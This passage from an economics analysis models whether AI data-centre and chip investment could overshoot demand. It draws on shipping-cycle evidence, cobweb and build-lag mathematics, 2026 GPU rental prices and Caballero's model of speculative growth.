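Their estimates suggest that 68% of a surge in demand remained from one year to the next, while owners acted as if 80% did. After three years, owners would still expect about half of the surge to remain, when less than a third did. Owners also anticipated only half of their rivals' response. If every owner expands by 20%, each expects the whole fleet to grow by only 10%. If each extra 1% of ships lowers rents by 2%, owners expect rents to fall by 20%, but rents actually fall by 40%.

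The two errors do more damage together. Owners who overestimated demand but understood their rivals would expect a wave of new ships to compete away the profits, so they wouldn't pay much extra for a ship. Consistent with this, the model fits the data best when owners make both mistakes. Its misfit score is 107 with fully rational owners, 68 when owners misjudge only demand, 60 when they misjudge only their rivals, and 46 when they misjudge both. Extra parameters always help a model fit, but both errors are also statistically distinguishable from zero. Firms still make both mistakes in the version Greenwood and Hanson published in 2015.

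Another possible explanation is that owners knew returns would be low and accepted them, perhaps because investors take on risk more willingly in good times. Greenwood and Hanson can't rule this out entirely, but predicted returns fell as low as −43%, and it is hard to see why anyone would knowingly accept that. Shipping also became riskier after booms, which should have made owners demand higher returns.

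Some shipping history doesn't fit a simple return-chasing rule. Many owners ordered ships around 1983, when rents were very low, because they expected a recovery. Demand did recover, but so many owners had ordered that the new ships kept rents down until 1986. When rents peaked in 1990, hardly anyone overbuilt. None of the four rules would have produced the 1983 orders, but owners' neglect of their rivals' orders explains them well.

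This is a reason to represent rivals' orders separately in a takeoff model. The simplest way is to track all capacity under construction and let each investor count only a fraction of it when forecasting returns. A fraction of zero gives the naive investors of the cobweb model. The shipping data are inconsistent with zero, and the estimated fraction for shipping was one half.

That fraction might be higher for AI, since a few large companies do much of the building and announce their budgets every quarter. But shipowners evidently paid too much even when they could know how many ships were on order. Clarkson, the broker that supplied the data to Greenwood and Hanson, has compiled full order-book figures since 1996, and the largest boom in the sample came after that.

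### Why don't investors learn?

The classic objection to all such rules comes from the economist John Muth, in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (1961). If an economist with a simple theory could predict prices better than the firms in an industry, someone could profit from that theory by speculating, running a better firm or selling forecasts. Such opportunities disappear only when firms' forecasts are, on average, as good as the theory's. Investors who keep making the same mistake lose money, and either learn or go out of business.

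Static expectations are a serious problem for a takeoff model that runs for decades, because it is implausible that investors who have been through three identical busts would walk into a fourth. Muth's argument probably explains why the naive cobweb model fails for ships, since owners anticipate some of the competition and their beliefs about demand are not wildly wrong.

But learning requires feedback, and a build lag delays it. Someone who orders a ship at the peak finds out two or three years later whether it was a good idea. By then they may have a recession or a war to blame, so the lesson isn't obvious. Historians count 22 peaks in shipping rates between 1741 and 2007, about one every twelve years. A shipowner might see three in a career, and the people who learned from one peak may have retired before the next. Greenwood and Hanson suggest that competition neglect may be strongest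 in industries like this, where feedback comes late and learning is slow.

Investors in AI data centres have even less experience to learn from, since their industry has not yet gone through a complete boom and bust. They know about the railway and telecom busts, and many fund managers were already expecting spending cuts in late 2026. But investors can know that busts happen and still not know whether this year's order is too large.

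Muth's clever outsider also needs a way to bet against the boom. An owner who thinks there are too many ships can sell one, but the fleet doesn't shrink, because the buyer will keep the ship in service. Someone who thinks there are too many data centres can borrow shares in the companies that own them, sell the shares, and hope to buy them back for less. If a share worth $50 sells for $100 and climbs to $200 before it falls, someone who sold it at $100 is down $100 and may have to buy it back at a loss before the price drops.

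Traders who know what shares are worth demand a premium for betting against extrapolators because such bets are risky. Greenwood and Shleifer (2012) built a model on this idea in an early draft of *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns*. In the model, these traders reduce the mispricing but don't remove it.

These replies show how mistakes can persist, but none of them justifies assuming that investors never learn. A modeller could let λ, γ or θ shrink after each bust, or let investors count more of their rivals' orders. If the model then has one large early bust and little afterwards, Muth's objection matters a good deal for forecasts of 2050 but much less for forecasts of 2030.

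### Managers, lenders and shareholders

So far "investors" have been one group, but in an AI company, managers decide what they would like to build, lenders decide how much the company can borrow, and shareholders influence how much it can raise by selling stock. Greenwood and Hanson model a single typical owner and take no position on whether the mistakes in shipping came from managers or from the people who financed them.

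In a model of AI investment, the result can depend on whether managers and lenders form expectations differently. Suppose a company has no cash of its own, its managers expect the trend in returns to continue, and its lenders have adaptive expectations. After returns of 10%, 15% and 20%, the managers want to order 40% of existing capacity, but the lenders will finance only 22.5%. When the return drops to 12%, the lenders would still finance 18.3%, but the managers no longer want to order anything, so orders fall from 22.5% to zero. The lenders' caution limited the boom and the managers' pessimism caused the bust, so a single rule fitted to the company's orders would describe neither group.

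In a company with plenty of cash, the managers' expectations matter most, but the recent shift towards borrowing gives lenders more say. Aldasoro and colleagues found a mismatch between loan margins and share prices, which suggests that lenders and shareholders have different forecasts.

The survey of chief financial officers doesn't show how managers forecast when they decide whether to invest. Their answers closely follow those of small investors, with a correlation of 0.77, but the question was about the American stock market over the next year, and companies don't approve data centres on that basis. Greenwood and Shleifer also found that more companies went public when investors were optimistic, and they suggest that firms may be among the more rational participants, selling shares to people who overvalue them. An executive who thinks the company's shares are too expensive can sell some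 and use the proceeds to order chips for reasons unrelated to last year's return.

### Why share prices can't calibrate construction orders

A common mistake is to estimate a rule from share prices, which are easy to find, and then use it to predict construction orders. People make this mistake because "return" can mean either what shareholders gain or what data centres earn. If a company's shares rise from $100 to $120, shareholders have earned 20%, even if its data centres earned the same 10% as the year before. A modeller who uses the 20% in the order equation gets a building boom that the data centres' earnings don't support.

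The estimates also depend on the length of the time step. The λ of 0.44 from the surveys is a quarterly value. The equivalent in a model with yearly steps is about 0.90, because the forecast adjusts four times a year. Using 0.44 in a yearly model would make investors' memory four times too long. Even the converted value applies to people who can sell their shares the same day, whereas a company that has ordered a data centre is committed for years.

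Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, apply a statistical test for explosive growth to the share prices of AI-related companies. The test places a speculative episode in Nvidia's shares between January and August 2024. It may be a good way to date exuberance among shareholders, but it would have been a very poor guide to orders. A rule that cut construction when the episode ended would have put the bust in late 2024, but the big technology companies went on to roughly double their capital spending.

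A better calibration would follow the shipping study and compare orders with what the equipment earned. For AI, that requires data on chip rental prices, the share of time chips are in use, running costs, and order and delivery dates. Forecasts that managers and lenders wrote down before committing money would be even more useful, because researchers would not have to infer expectations from what people built.

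## Calculating when return-chasing overshoots

In the previous section's order rule, the parameter b sets how strongly orders respond to expected returns. Investors close a shortage gradually without overbuilding when b is small, but they overbuild if b exceeds a threshold. A model simple enough to solve by hand gives this threshold, which depends heavily on the build lag.

### From rents to orders

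Let K be capacity and K* the capacity that would earn exactly the normal return. The model follows one variable, the log gap between them:

$$k=\ln\frac{K}{K^*}$$

For small gaps, k is close to the percentage gap. A k of −0.20 is a shortage of about 18%, and a k of 0.10 is an excess of about 10%.

Excess capacity lowers rents, and the price elasticity of demand determines how far. With an elasticity of 0.5, owners have to cut rents by about 20% to fill 10% more capacity. With an elasticity of 2, a cut of 5% is enough.

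Lower rents then reduce orders. In the earlier example, the normal return and the yearly wear were both 10% and b was 2. Leaving running costs aside, a dollar of capacity must rent for 20 cents a year to earn the normal return. A 1% fall in rent takes 0.2 percentage points off that return, and investors who expect the lower return to last cut their orders by 0.4% of capacity. Dividing this 0.4 by the elasticity, written ε, gives the response strength:

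$$a=\frac{b\,(r^*+d)}{\varepsilon}$$

So a is the fraction of the gap that investors try to close in each period. In the example, a is 0.4 if the elasticity is 1 and 0.8 if it is 0.5, because the customers differ, although investors behave the same way in both cases.

### When orders arrive within the period

Suppose that whatever investors order in one period is in service by the next. They replace worn-out machines and close a fraction a of the gap, which leaves

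$$k(t+1)=k(t)-a\,k(t)=(1-a)\,k(t)$$

Each period multiplies the gap by 1 − a. If a is below 1, the multiplier is positive, so a shortage shrinks without becoming an excess. Starting from a gap of −0.20, a = 0.5 gives −0.10 and then −0.05. If a is between 1 and 2, the multiplier is negative but smaller than 1 in size, so the gap alternates between excess and shortage and shrinks each period. From the same start, a = 1.5 gives 0.10 and then −0.05. If a is above 2, the swings grow, and a = 2.5 gives 0.30 and then −0.45.

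This is related to the cobweb model. Poitras (2023), in *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability, and Price Expectations*, traces the theory to three economists who published in 1930, apparently independently, and its name to Nicholas Kaldor in 1934. Ezekiel (1938), in *The Cobweb Theorem*, classified the swings as convergent, continuous or divergent, and extended the analysis to supply delays of two or three periods. In the original model, farmers choose their entire crop anew each season, so a shortage always leads to an excess. Ovens and chips last for years, and their owners decide only how many to add, so a smooth approach to equilibrium is possible here.

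An early dispute over potatoes shows how precisely one has to know these numbers. Henry Moore, an American economist, had estimated that a price change of 1 altered the supply of potatoes a year later by 0.801 and demand at once by 0.702 (both measured relative to trend). Umberto Ricci pointed out that on these figures any imbalance would grow by 14% a year, and he declared the market's equilibrium "lost forever". He also showed that a slightly different supply curve would give steady or shrinking swings. A supply figure about an eighth lower than Moore's would be enough to stop the swings from growing.

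The bakery town had a much stronger response. It went from four bakeries, with room for six, to twelve in a year, so k rose from −0.41 to 0.69, which implies an a of 2.7. The formula then predicts fewer than two bakeries the following year. But orders for new ovens can't fall below zero, and only about one oven in ten wears out each year, so the town needs between six and seven years to get from twelve bakeries back to six. With durable equipment, a very strong response therefore leads to a long glut rather than ever larger swings. The equation is reliable only while the excess is small enough that investors are still ordering some equipment.

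### One more period of delay

Now suppose delivery takes one period longer. The capacity that arrives between t and t + 1 then reflects the gap that investors saw at t − 1:

$$k(t+1)=k(t)-a\,k(t-1)$$

The way to solve this is to look for paths on which the gap is multiplied by the same number, x, every period. Substituting k(t) = xᵗ and simplifying gives a quadratic:

$$x^2-x+a=0,\qquad x=\frac{1\pm\sqrt{1-4a}}{2}$$

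As long as a is at most 1/4, both solutions are real numbers between 0 and 1, and a steady shortage fades without turning into an excess. Above 1/4, the number under the root is negative and the solutions are complex, so k swings back and forth across zero. The two complex solutions are equal in size and their product is a, so each has size √a. The swings are multiplied by √a each period, so they shrink if a is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

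One extra period of delay has lowered the threshold for overshoot from 1 to 1/4, and the threshold for growing swings from 2 to 1. With m extra periods, overshoot begins at

$$a=\frac{m^m}{(m+1)^{m+1}}$$

which is 0.15 for two extra periods and 0.11 for three.

The table gives k under four assumptions. In each case, a is 0.8 and a 20% shortage has lasted two periods, with nothing on order before the shortage began.

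| Period | No extra delay | One extra period, orders ignored | One extra period, half of orders counted | One extra period, all orders counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 2 | −0.008 | 0.12 | 0.056 | −0.008 |
| 3 | −0.002 | 0.152 | 0.050 | −0.002 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.066 | −0.015 | 0 |

In the second column, investors in period 0 see a 20% shortage and order 16% more capacity, although the 16% they ordered a period earlier is about to arrive. The earlier order cuts the shortage to 4% in period 1, and the new one then turns it into a 12% excess. Investors also place a small order in period 1, because capacity is still slightly short, and its arrival raises the excess to 15%. The swings then fade, each about 70% as large as the one before.

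Investors who subtract what is already on order avoid overshooting. In period 0 they see a shortage of 20% with 16% on the way, and order four-fifths of the remaining 4%. Their path is the same as with no extra delay, so the delay causes overshooting only because investors overlook orders that they or others have already placed.

Greenwood and Hanson estimate that shipowners anticipated about half of their rivals' response. If AI investors likewise counted half of the outstanding orders, the excess would peak at a little under 6%, overshoot would begin at an a of 0.34, and swings would grow only if a exceeded 2. Publishing order books and construction plans could therefore greatly limit an AI overshoot, provided investors used them. Futures on chip rents might also help, if the traders don't chase returns themselves. Two big exchange operators, ICE and CME, have announced plans for such futures,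 according to Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market*.

The results above assume static expectations, and other forecasting rules change the path. Adaptive investors with a λ of 0.5 who are used to a 20% shortage overshoot by 22%, compared with 15% under static expectations, because they take longer to believe the shortage is over. Trend-followers with a γ of 1 overshoot by only 12%, but they then cut orders so sharply that capacity is 20% short again two periods later, and each later swing tends to be larger than the last. Trend-followers' swings grow when *a* exceeds 0.62.

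### How growth hides a bust

The gap k measures capacity against demand, so you can't tell from it whether total spending is rising or falling. Spending fell in the bakery town even under the planner, who made no mistake. In a fast-growing industry, spending can keep rising even when everyone has overbuilt.

Suppose firms own 100 units of capacity, a fifth of which wears out each year, and demand doubles. To keep up, they order 20 units for replacement and 100 for expansion, 120 in all. The next year demand grows by only 30%. They now need 260 units, so they order 40 for replacement and 60 for expansion. Investment has fallen 17%, from 120 to 100, even though capacity matched demand in both years.

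If the firms had overbuilt by 15% in the first year, they would have ordered 150 units and ended up with 230. Of these, 46 would then wear out, and the firms would need 76 new ones to reach the required 260. Investment would fall from 150 to 76, or by 49%. The overshoot would turn a modest dip in investment into a bust, even though capacity would still grow by 13% that year.

If demand had doubled again instead, the firms would have needed 400 units. With 184 left after wear, they would have ordered 216, 44% more than the year before. Rents would have been a little low for a while, but the mistake would not have been visible in the spending figures. In this example, investment falls if demand grows by less than 40% when capacity was right, or by less than 67% when capacity was 15% too high.

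AI capacity has recently grown even faster than in the example. Epoch AI estimates that the combined peak speed of all AI chips sold grew 2.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, and that their capacity for running AI systems on long, many-step tasks grew 4.6-fold (reported in Russian in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026). If demand for compute grows 2.6-fold a year and owners only replace worn-out chips, demand catches up with a 15% excess in less than eight weeks. With 30% annual growth this takes about six months, and with 3% almost five years.

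Epoch AI expects growth in this second measure to slow, partly because the latest change of chip generation was unusually large. It estimates that Nvidia's GB300 can handle eight times as much of this work as the older H200, but that the next generation will improve on the GB300 by a factor of only 2.2. A slowdown in supply would not by itself expose an overshoot, because demand would also have to slow relative to what investors have already ordered.

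Growth can also keep rents high until an overshoot begins. Suppose investors respond to shortages but never build ahead of demand. If demand grows by 17% a year and a is 0.8, capacity stays about 20% short for as long as that growth continues, because each year's orders only match that year's growth. If demand then stops growing, k follows the second column of the table, from a 4% shortage to excesses of 12% and 15%. Owners collect high rents for years and find out about the excess only after placing the orders that cause it.

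### Swings that come from the time step

A simulation that moves in yearly steps delays every reaction, even if the modeller has left out the build lag, because nobody in it can respond until the next step. Suppose chips arrive the moment investors order them, and investors close the gap at a rate of 2.5 a year. In yearly steps a is 2.5, and k goes from −0.20 to 0.30 and then −0.45. In quarterly steps a is 0.625, and the shortage shrinks smoothly to less than half a per cent by the end of the year, so the swings in the yearly version come from the length of the step.

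One can check for this by shortening the step, reducing a in proportion and keeping the build lag the same in years. If the periods in the case worked above are years, capacity arrives between one and two years after the shortage that prompted it, or a year and a half on average. With continuous ordering and a fixed lag of a year and a half, the excess still peaks at 14%, compared with 15% in the original calculation.

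Continuous ordering also gives thresholds that don't depend on anyone's choice of step. With a now measured per year and a build lag of L years, the equation is

$$\frac{dk}{dt}=-a\,k(t-L)$$

A gap can fade smoothly at rate u only if a = ue^(−uL), and the right-hand side is at most 1/(eL). So overshoot begins when aL exceeds 1/e, or about 0.37. The swings grow when aL exceeds π/2, or about 1.57. When aL equals π/2, k oscillates with constant amplitude and a period of four build lags.

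Larson (1967), in *The Quiddity of the Cobweb Theorem*, derived the same cycle, four times as long as the production lag, for producers who expand or contract in proportion to current profits, and argued that it explains pig prices better than the cobweb does. Farmers need about twelve months to produce a pig for market, so the cobweb implies a two-year cycle, but the actual cycle usually lasted about four years. If an AI data centre takes 18 months to build, the cycle would last six years at the threshold, and longer if the swings were shrinking.

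Long time steps are a particular problem in takeoff models, since some of Davidson's simulated takeoffs last less than a year. A modeller who added return-chasing investors to a model with yearly steps, such as *GATE*, would have to round a six-month build lag to zero or a full year, and that choice could determine whether the model produces a bust.

### Build lags for AI

Epoch AI has estimated how long it takes to obtain compute on different scales. Renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time, buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, and upgrading an existing chip factory takes about two years. The table also includes slower projects and gives the thresholds calculated from the midpoint of each range. The last two columns are for investors with a b of 2 and a normal return of 10%, who own chips that last six years. For these investors, a is 0.53 divided by the elasticity.

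| Project | Build lag (years) | Overshoot if a is above | Growing swings if a is above | Overshoot if elasticity is below | Growing swings if elasticity is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | 0.5 | 0.74 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Data centre | 1–2 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| New chip factory | 4–5 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

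Renting is left out because it doesn't add to the industry's capacity. A company that rents chips today gets them from someone who ordered them earlier, and if every company tries to rent at once, they only bid up the price.

The lag that matters is that of the scarcest input. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya attributes high rents to a lack of electricity, according to IBTimes UK's *'Freefall': Ken Griffin's GPU Warning Gets Blunt Backing From Michael Burry*. If he is right, the row for power plants matters more than the one for chips. Some projects are unusually fast. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and with a lag that short, overshoot would begin only if *a* were at least about 1.1.

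Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute scale adds roughly a year to the lead time. Investors could therefore start to overshoot without changing their habits, just because their projects had grown. With an a of 0.2, for instance, they would overshoot when building very large data centres but not ordinary ones.

### How long chips last

In the formula for a, faster wear means a stronger response. A chip that lasts only three years has to earn back its cost sooner, so a given percentage change in rent changes its return by more. For the investors in the table, a three-year life would raise a from 0.53 to 0.87 at an elasticity of 1. Faster wear also ends a glut sooner. If demand stayed flat and owners ordered no new chips, a 15% excess would last about four months with three-year chips and about nine months with six-year chips.

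*Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) describes a dispute over GPU lifetimes between companies that favour a longer life and critics who think about three years is right. Rents in 2026 supported the longer life. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that every Nvidia chip tracked by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz rented for 9% to 143% more than it would have if its value had declined evenly over six years. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than it had in January.

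But a shortage keeps old chips in service that owners would scrap in a glut, so lifetimes measured during a boom are probably too long for the bust that follows. There are already signs of a limit. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, groups advertised rents by the age of the chip. Between October 2024 and November 2026 the median for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 an hour, while the median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. (The providers and chips on offer changed over those two years, so part of the difference may come from the mix.)

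### How much more compute people would buy if it were cheaper

The elasticity is the least well supported of these numbers. There seems to be no published estimate for compute, and the evidence people usually cite is inconclusive.

AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text. Token prices have fallen by more than 90% since 2023, while total spending roughly doubled in the year to mid-2026, according to the Los Angeles Times article *With token prices collapsing and regulation rising, AI’s pricing power looks fragile* (2026). The rise in spending would imply a price elasticity of demand above 1 if nothing else had changed, but AI systems also became more useful, so people would have bought more of their output even at the old price. Better algorithms also reduced the computation needed for each token, so a token can become cheaper while an hour on a chip becomes more expensive,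 as happened in 2026.

Ken Griffin, who founded the hedge fund Citadel, expects a low elasticity, at least in a glut. He warned that rents would go into "freefall" if the supply of chips exceeded demand, as telecom prices did after companies laid too much fibre. Running an installed chip for an extra hour costs its owner little, so owners would accept very low rents rather than leave chips idle. But how far rents have to fall depends on how many new uses become worthwhile as they drop. There may be many, since the Los Angeles Times also relays reports of customers limiting their use of AI because of the cost.

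With an elasticity of 1 and the 18-month lag of a data centre, the investors in the table have an a of 0.53. That puts AI past the threshold for overshooting but well below the threshold for growing swings, so it would have a boom and a bust followed by smaller swings. Avoiding an overshoot would take an elasticity above 2.2, which is possible but risky to assume. Growing swings would take an elasticity of about 0.5 or less.

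This placement depends on b being 2, a value chosen for illustration rather than estimated. At an elasticity of 1, overshoot begins at a b of about 0.9, meaning that investors add a little under 1% of capacity for each extra percentage point of expected return. That is a mild response for an industry whose capacity more than doubles in a year. The stock-market surveys, however, imply that people's forecasts move only about a tenth as much as the adaptive rule implies. If AI investors' forecasts moved as little, a would be about 0.05 and none of the lags in the table would produce an overshoot. Investors would also avoid an overshoot if they counted all the capacity on order. So the case for an AI overshoot assumes that investors give recent returns a fair amount of weight and give less to one another's plans.

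### Chip rents up to late 2026

Rents are the most direct sign of whether k is currently negative or positive, and for most of 2026 they indicated a shortage. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described a run on chips after demand for Anthropic's systems soared, and a 40% rise in rents for the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reported that the cloud company Nebius raised its prices by 17% to 21% on 1 October. Its price for the B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, rose from $7.85 to $9.50 an hour.

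The severity of the shortage is less certain because the measures differ widely. In the data Andreessen Horowitz used, rents for the B200, a slightly older chip, had risen 120% since January. In Silicon Data's figures, they had risen from just under $5 an hour to between $5.50 and $5.80 by August. In mid-October, the H100's transaction price was $2.74 an hour, while its median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A modeller should use one measure throughout, preferably one based on transactions, since owners may advertise a high price while giving discounts privately.

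The signs became mixed in late November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a "sudden overhang of supply". EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports changes over a single week. Waters (2026), in *The Pump Before the Dump*, relays a SemiAnalysis note that SpaceX had cut the rent on its newest Nvidia chips by as much as 35%. That would be a large discount if correct, but the report is secondhand.

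The overhang may have little to do with overbuilding. On 16 November the US government stopped Chinese firms from renting advanced Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. Operators in South-East Asia then began to offload machines, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), a weak source that draws on other outlets and a note from a Goldman Sachs specialist. It reports that a B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in America in late November, about 7% less than in October, while rents in China had risen by nearly 10% since mid-November. If investors had simply built too many chips, rents would probably have fallen in both places.

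Whether $7.19 is still above the normal level depends on how long the chips last. A B300 rented around the clock at that price brings in about $63,000 a year. US listings for eight-chip servers come to $96,000 to $150,000 per chip. If servers and networking make up 65% of the total cost, as they do at Google, then adding the building and power supply brings the total to about $148,000 to $230,000 per chip. A year's rent is 27% to 43% of that. To earn a normal return of 10%, the yearly rent must be 27% of the total cost if the chips last six years and 43% if they last three, before paying for electricity or allowing for idle hours. So late-November rents were probably adequate if the chips last six years and clearly too low if they last three. The return would be much higher at $10.85, EconoTimes' figure for the same chip.

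The export rule could also help estimate the missing elasticity. Economists estimate demand by looking for changes in supply that are unrelated to what customers want, and the rule released chips onto the market outside China for reasons unrelated to the remaining customers' demand. A 7% fall in rents would imply an elasticity of about 0.5 if the released chips added 3.5% to the capacity on offer there, or about 2 if they added 14%. Those values are close to the two thresholds for an ordinary data centre, so a count of the released machines would be useful.

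## Adding share prices that run ahead of returns

High share prices make it cheaper to raise money, so they can start a building boom before any data centre has earned more. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models this for a whole economy. Over-optimistic investors push up the price of capital, which encourages construction, and the economy may keep the added capital after the price falls. Caballero has revised the paper several times since December 2025, and its central claim changed between February and June.

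### From prices to investment

Tobin's q is the market value of installed capital divided by the cost of replacing it. If investors value a data centre at $120 million and could build another for $100 million, q is 1.2 and building is attractive. Caballero's investment rule is

$$\frac{\dot K}{K}=\psi\ln q-\delta$$

The left side is the yearly growth rate of capital K, δ is the share of it that wears out each year, and ψ measures how strongly investment responds to the price. In the paper's numerical example, ψ is 0.4 and δ is 5%, so investment just replaces what wears out when q is 1.13.

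Capital grows by 2.3% a year when q is 1.20. If q then falls by 4%, to 1.15, investment drops by 23%, but capital still grows by 0.6% a year.

The rule also means that a high price can't last. In a steady state, which would continue indefinitely if undisturbed, capital neither grows nor shrinks, so q must be 1.13 however much capital there is. Caballero points out in his version of 11 June 2026 that the price has to come down whether the boom succeeds or fails.

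### Three steady states

Firms in the model can use capital as ordinary equipment or as AI that does workers' tasks. AI isn't worth buying until ordinary equipment is fairly plentiful. After that, firms put two-thirds of each additional dollar into AI and one-third into equipment. The combined human and AI workforce then grows at the same rate as the equipment, so the return on capital stops falling. The return starts falling again once AI reaches a limit set by data, power or firms' ability to reorganise.

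The income from AI's work goes to the people who own it. Workers in the model spend everything they earn, whereas owners value wealth for its own sake and save more as they get richer. Richer owners are therefore content with a lower return. In a steady state the interest rate is

$$R=\frac{\rho}{1+\theta W}$$

where W is the owners' wealth, ρ is their impatience (7%) and θ is the strength of their taste for wealth (1 in the example).

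When firms first start using AI, a unit of capital pays 8.90 cents a year, but owners need 9.04 cents to cover wear and interest. When AI reaches its ceiling, capital still pays 8.90 cents, but the owners are richer and need only 8.68 cents. Capital that was not worth building at the start would therefore be worth keeping by then. This produces three steady states, shown here for the paper's settings.

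| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital (low state = 100) | 100 | 111 | 133 |
| AI as a share of all capital | 0% | 5% | 11% |
| Output (low state = 100) | 100 | 104 | 111 |
| Interest rate | 3.0% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| Workers' share of income | 67% | 65% | 62% |
| Wage (low state = 100) | 100 | 101 | 104 |

The middle state is unstable, and a boom has to push capital past it to reach the high state. An economy with slightly less capital than the middle state falls back to the low state, while one with slightly more can go on to the high state.

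### Why rational investors stay at the low state

If the high state is better for everyone in the long run, investors might bid up share prices in anticipation, which would finance the move. If they raise q from 1.13 to 1.18, a unit of capital still pays the same amount, so its yield after wear falls from 3.0% to 2.7%. The extra investment comes out of the owners' consumption, which drops by 62%.

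Owners who consume little now and expect to consume much more later require a high return, but capital is yielding less than before. Only a further rise in the share price could make up the difference, and a higher price draws more income into investment, until eventually the owners would have nothing left to consume. Rational investors foresee this, so they never bid the price up.

Rational investors can accept a price path that leads from above the middle state to the high state. Caballero assumes without proof that this path always begins above the middle state, and checks numerically that it does in the example.

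### A belief that fades

Optimism can move the economy out of the low state. Investors expect capital to pay x more than it really does, and x is the belief wedge. They price capital as if this extra return were permanent. As evidence fails to confirm it, they revise their estimate downwards:

$$x(t)=\frac{x_0}{1+h_0t}$$

Here x₀ is the initial belief wedge and h₀ is the initial speed of learning. The formula comes from a standard rule for combining a prior estimate with noisy evidence. h₀ is the variance of investors' initial estimate divided by the variance of a year's evidence, so investors learn faster when they are less sure of that estimate and the evidence is clearer. If a year's evidence has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an h₀ of 0.05 means the initial estimate has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, and an h₀ of 0.5 means it has one of about 14.

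Caballero sets x₀ to 0.05, or 5 points, and h₀ to 0.05, so the wedge takes 20 years to halve. With an h₀ of 0.5, it would take two years.

| Years since the start | Wedge, h₀ = 0.05 | Wedge, h₀ = 0.5 | Wedge, h₀ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Each later halving takes twice as long as the one before, because investors who have already seen a lot of evidence give less weight to each new year.

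Optimism raises investment in this economy only because the owners have a taste for wealth, which makes them save more when they expect higher returns. Without that taste (θ = 0), the interest rate would rise by the full 5 points and cancel optimism's effect on share prices, so investment would not rise.

### The race to the threshold

The boom succeeds if capital reaches the middle state before the wedge becomes too small to support the high price. Caballero's July 2026 revision gives a formula for the smallest wedge that is enough:

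$$x^*(K)=\theta\,(d-\bar q\,\delta)\,\big(K_M-\max\{K,K_{AI}\}\big)$$

In this formula, d is the payout per unit of capital while firms are deploying AI, q̄ is the steady-state price of 1.13, K_M is capital at the middle state, and K_AI is the capital at which firms start using AI. In the example, the required wedge starts at 0.29 points. It begins to fall once firms use AI and reaches zero at the middle state, because each unit of capital that firms install makes the owners richer and lowers the return the owners need.

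An initial wedge of 5 points is 17 times the minimum. The wedge has to start somewhat above the minimum because the belief fades from the first day, while the minimum doesn't fall until firms start using AI. A wedge barely above the minimum would also raise the price so little that capital would hardly grow.

With an h₀ of 0.05, capital crosses the threshold before the belief fades. The price then drifts down as the belief fades, and the economy keeps its new capital. With an h₀ of 1, the belief fades before capital reaches the threshold. The price drops to the path that leads back to the low state, investment no longer covers wear, and the capital stock slowly shrinks. In the July revision, the price has already slid back to 1.13 before this drop, so only the last part of the fall is sudden.

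The economy slides back very slowly. Near the low state, it loses about 3.6% of its excess capital a year, so half of the excess remains after 19 years.

A successful boom can also lead to overbuilding. After 20 years of slow learning, investors' expectations are still 2.5 points too high. If that belief were permanent, it would support a capital stock of about 175 on the table's scale, compared with 133 in the true high state. Capital can therefore rise past the high state and shrink back towards it over decades. The June charts omit most of this because Caballero makes the belief fade faster after the threshold so that the arrival fits on the charts.

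### Who bears the loss

The owners of capital fund the boom by consuming less, and they earn less than they expected throughout. If the interest rate is 7% and 5 percentage points of the expected return never materialize, they earn 2%. They also take the loss when the price of capital falls.

If the boom succeeds, the owners end up richer than they began, but this may not make up for the years of low consumption. The more optimistic they are at the start, the less they consume. As their initial belief approaches the largest the economy can support, their consumption approaches zero and their overall loss grows without limit, even though the boom succeeds.

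Workers can't end up worse off than they started in the model, because more capital either raises wages or leaves them unchanged, and capital never drops below its starting point. Wages return to their starting level after a failed boom and are about 4% higher after a successful one, although workers then receive a smaller share of total income.

This protection depends on assumptions that a real bust would violate. Everyone in the model always has a job, and workers own no shares, so nobody loses a construction job or part of a pension. The model also has no lenders, although data-centre builders have borrowed heavily. Caballero lists the single sector and single representative owner among the model's simplifications, and expects that relaxing them would change who gains and loses but not the main mechanism.

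### What changed after February

In Caballero's draft of February 2026, the economy could reach the high state without anyone making a mistake. If investors became optimistic together, the price jumped, capital grew, and the lower interest rate at the high state eventually justified the price. The boom was fragile, however, because a loss of confidence at any point along the way could lower the price. The lower price would cut investment, and the weaker economy would confirm the pessimism.

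The two versions treat the owners' consumption differently. The February draft used a fixed rule in which owners consumed more whenever their wealth rose. A jump in share prices therefore raised both consumption and investment, although the economy's income had not risen. At that draft's settings, a price just half a per cent above its steady-state level would commit all of the owners' income to investment, and they would also consume more under the rule.

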